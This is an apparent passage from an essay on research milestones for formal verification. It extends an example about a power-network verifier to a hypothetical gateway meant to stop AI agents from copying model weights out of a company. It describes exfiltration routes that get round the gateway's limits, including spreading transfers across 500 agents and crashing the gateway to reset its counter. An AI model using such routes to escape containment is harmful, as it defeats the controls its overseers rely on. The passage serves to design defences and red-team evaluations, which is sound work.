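The verifier settled every network within its budget, so a better verifier would not have prevented the failure, and the next grant should go to training. Network 4 earned the most but was unsafe. At a reading of 116.2 MW it supplied 18.9 MW instead of the required 19.2, so the line could have carried 100.3 MW. With the one-line guard, the operator could use this network safely and would probably keep most of the extra income.

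### The same steps for an AI agent's gateway

In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked permission frameworks for AI agents as the third most important area of AI security. Such a framework decides what an agent may do outside its own program, and ordinary software can enforce it. Suppose a company's agents could reach the 4,000-gigabyte weights of a valuable model from the servers they run on. All outgoing traffic passes through one program, the gateway. A weak milestone would be "machine-checked proofs for 90 per cent of the gateway's functions".

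The hazard is that agents copy the weights to an outside computer. If the gateway lets out no more than 1 gigabyte a day, copying them takes 4,000 days, or about 11 years. But if the formula limits each agent separately and the company runs 500, they can finish in eight days. The limit has to cover all agents together, which makes the proof harder because it must handle many programs sending data at the same time. Even then, the property doesn't protect a password, which is only a few bytes. Preventing that leak would take a separate rule about where agents may send data.

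The other requirements carry over with some changes. Software has no numerical precision to fix, but the proof should cover the compiled program that runs on the servers. Attacks by an independent red team replace the held-out instances. ARIA's budget is a reasonable model. It allows six weeks of building and verifying and an average of up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. A gateway that blocks all traffic would satisfy the limit vacuously, so the milestone also requires the gateway to deliver 99.9 per cent of permitted messages on time.

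The red team should attack an ordinary, unverified gateway as well. If nobody can break either one, the attackers may be weak. Measures of effort need an equally careful baseline. ARIA puts the verification of seL4 at about 27 person-years, compared with around 11 in the 2015 estimate. The larger figure probably includes work on tools and methods. A target of "one-tenth the effort of seL4" could therefore mean 2.7 person-years or 1.1.

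Failure means that an attacker gets more than 1 gigabyte out in a day by any route that the team did not list in advance as outside the proof. Suppose the proofs cover the whole gateway and a second checker accepts them. The red team tries 20 attacks. Five succeed against the ordinary gateway and one succeeds against the verified gateway. The verified gateway's specification limits the data sent "since the program started", and the red team found a way to crash the gateway, so each restart resets the count to zero. With one restart a minute, 1,440 gigabytes could leave in a day, and the weights would be gone in less than three days.

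The project fails despite complete proof coverage and a correct proof. The specification was wrong, and neither the verifier nor the proof checker could have detected the error. The repair is probably small. The team can add restarts to the specification and change the gateway to save its count to disk, and could test the repair in the next eight-week cycle.

### Which research each version rewards

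Researchers will put their effort where a milestone gives credit for it. The table shows how that changes as the sponsor adds requirements.

| Milestone | Research it would reward |
|---|---|
| Top three in VNN-COMP | Support for every benchmark, tuning and fast GPU code |
| 3,000 properties verified | Quick answers on small networks, including searches for counterexamples |
| Adding a named system at its deployed precision | Verification of rounded arithmetic and compiled code |
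| Adding a property traced to a hazard | Models of physical systems and attackers, built with engineers |
| Adding held-out instances and a fixed budget | General methods, and networks that are easy to verify |
| Adding a baseline | Training that keeps performance high, and simple guards |
| Adding a proof check and a vacuity test | Verifiers that write down their proofs, and tools that test specifications |
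| Adding a definition of failure | Honest estimates of what a method can do |

The strict versions also favour teams that can reach a working system in a year or two, and they give no credit for a new way of bounding attention that might take a decade to help anyone. A public contest spreads such ideas better, because other teams can copy a winning method. ARIA planned to judge its theory teams mainly on how much they built on one another's work, and partly on reviewers' opinions. Those criteria are much easier to game than the battery milestone, but a sponsor who applied the full list to every project would probably get safer batteries and few new methods.
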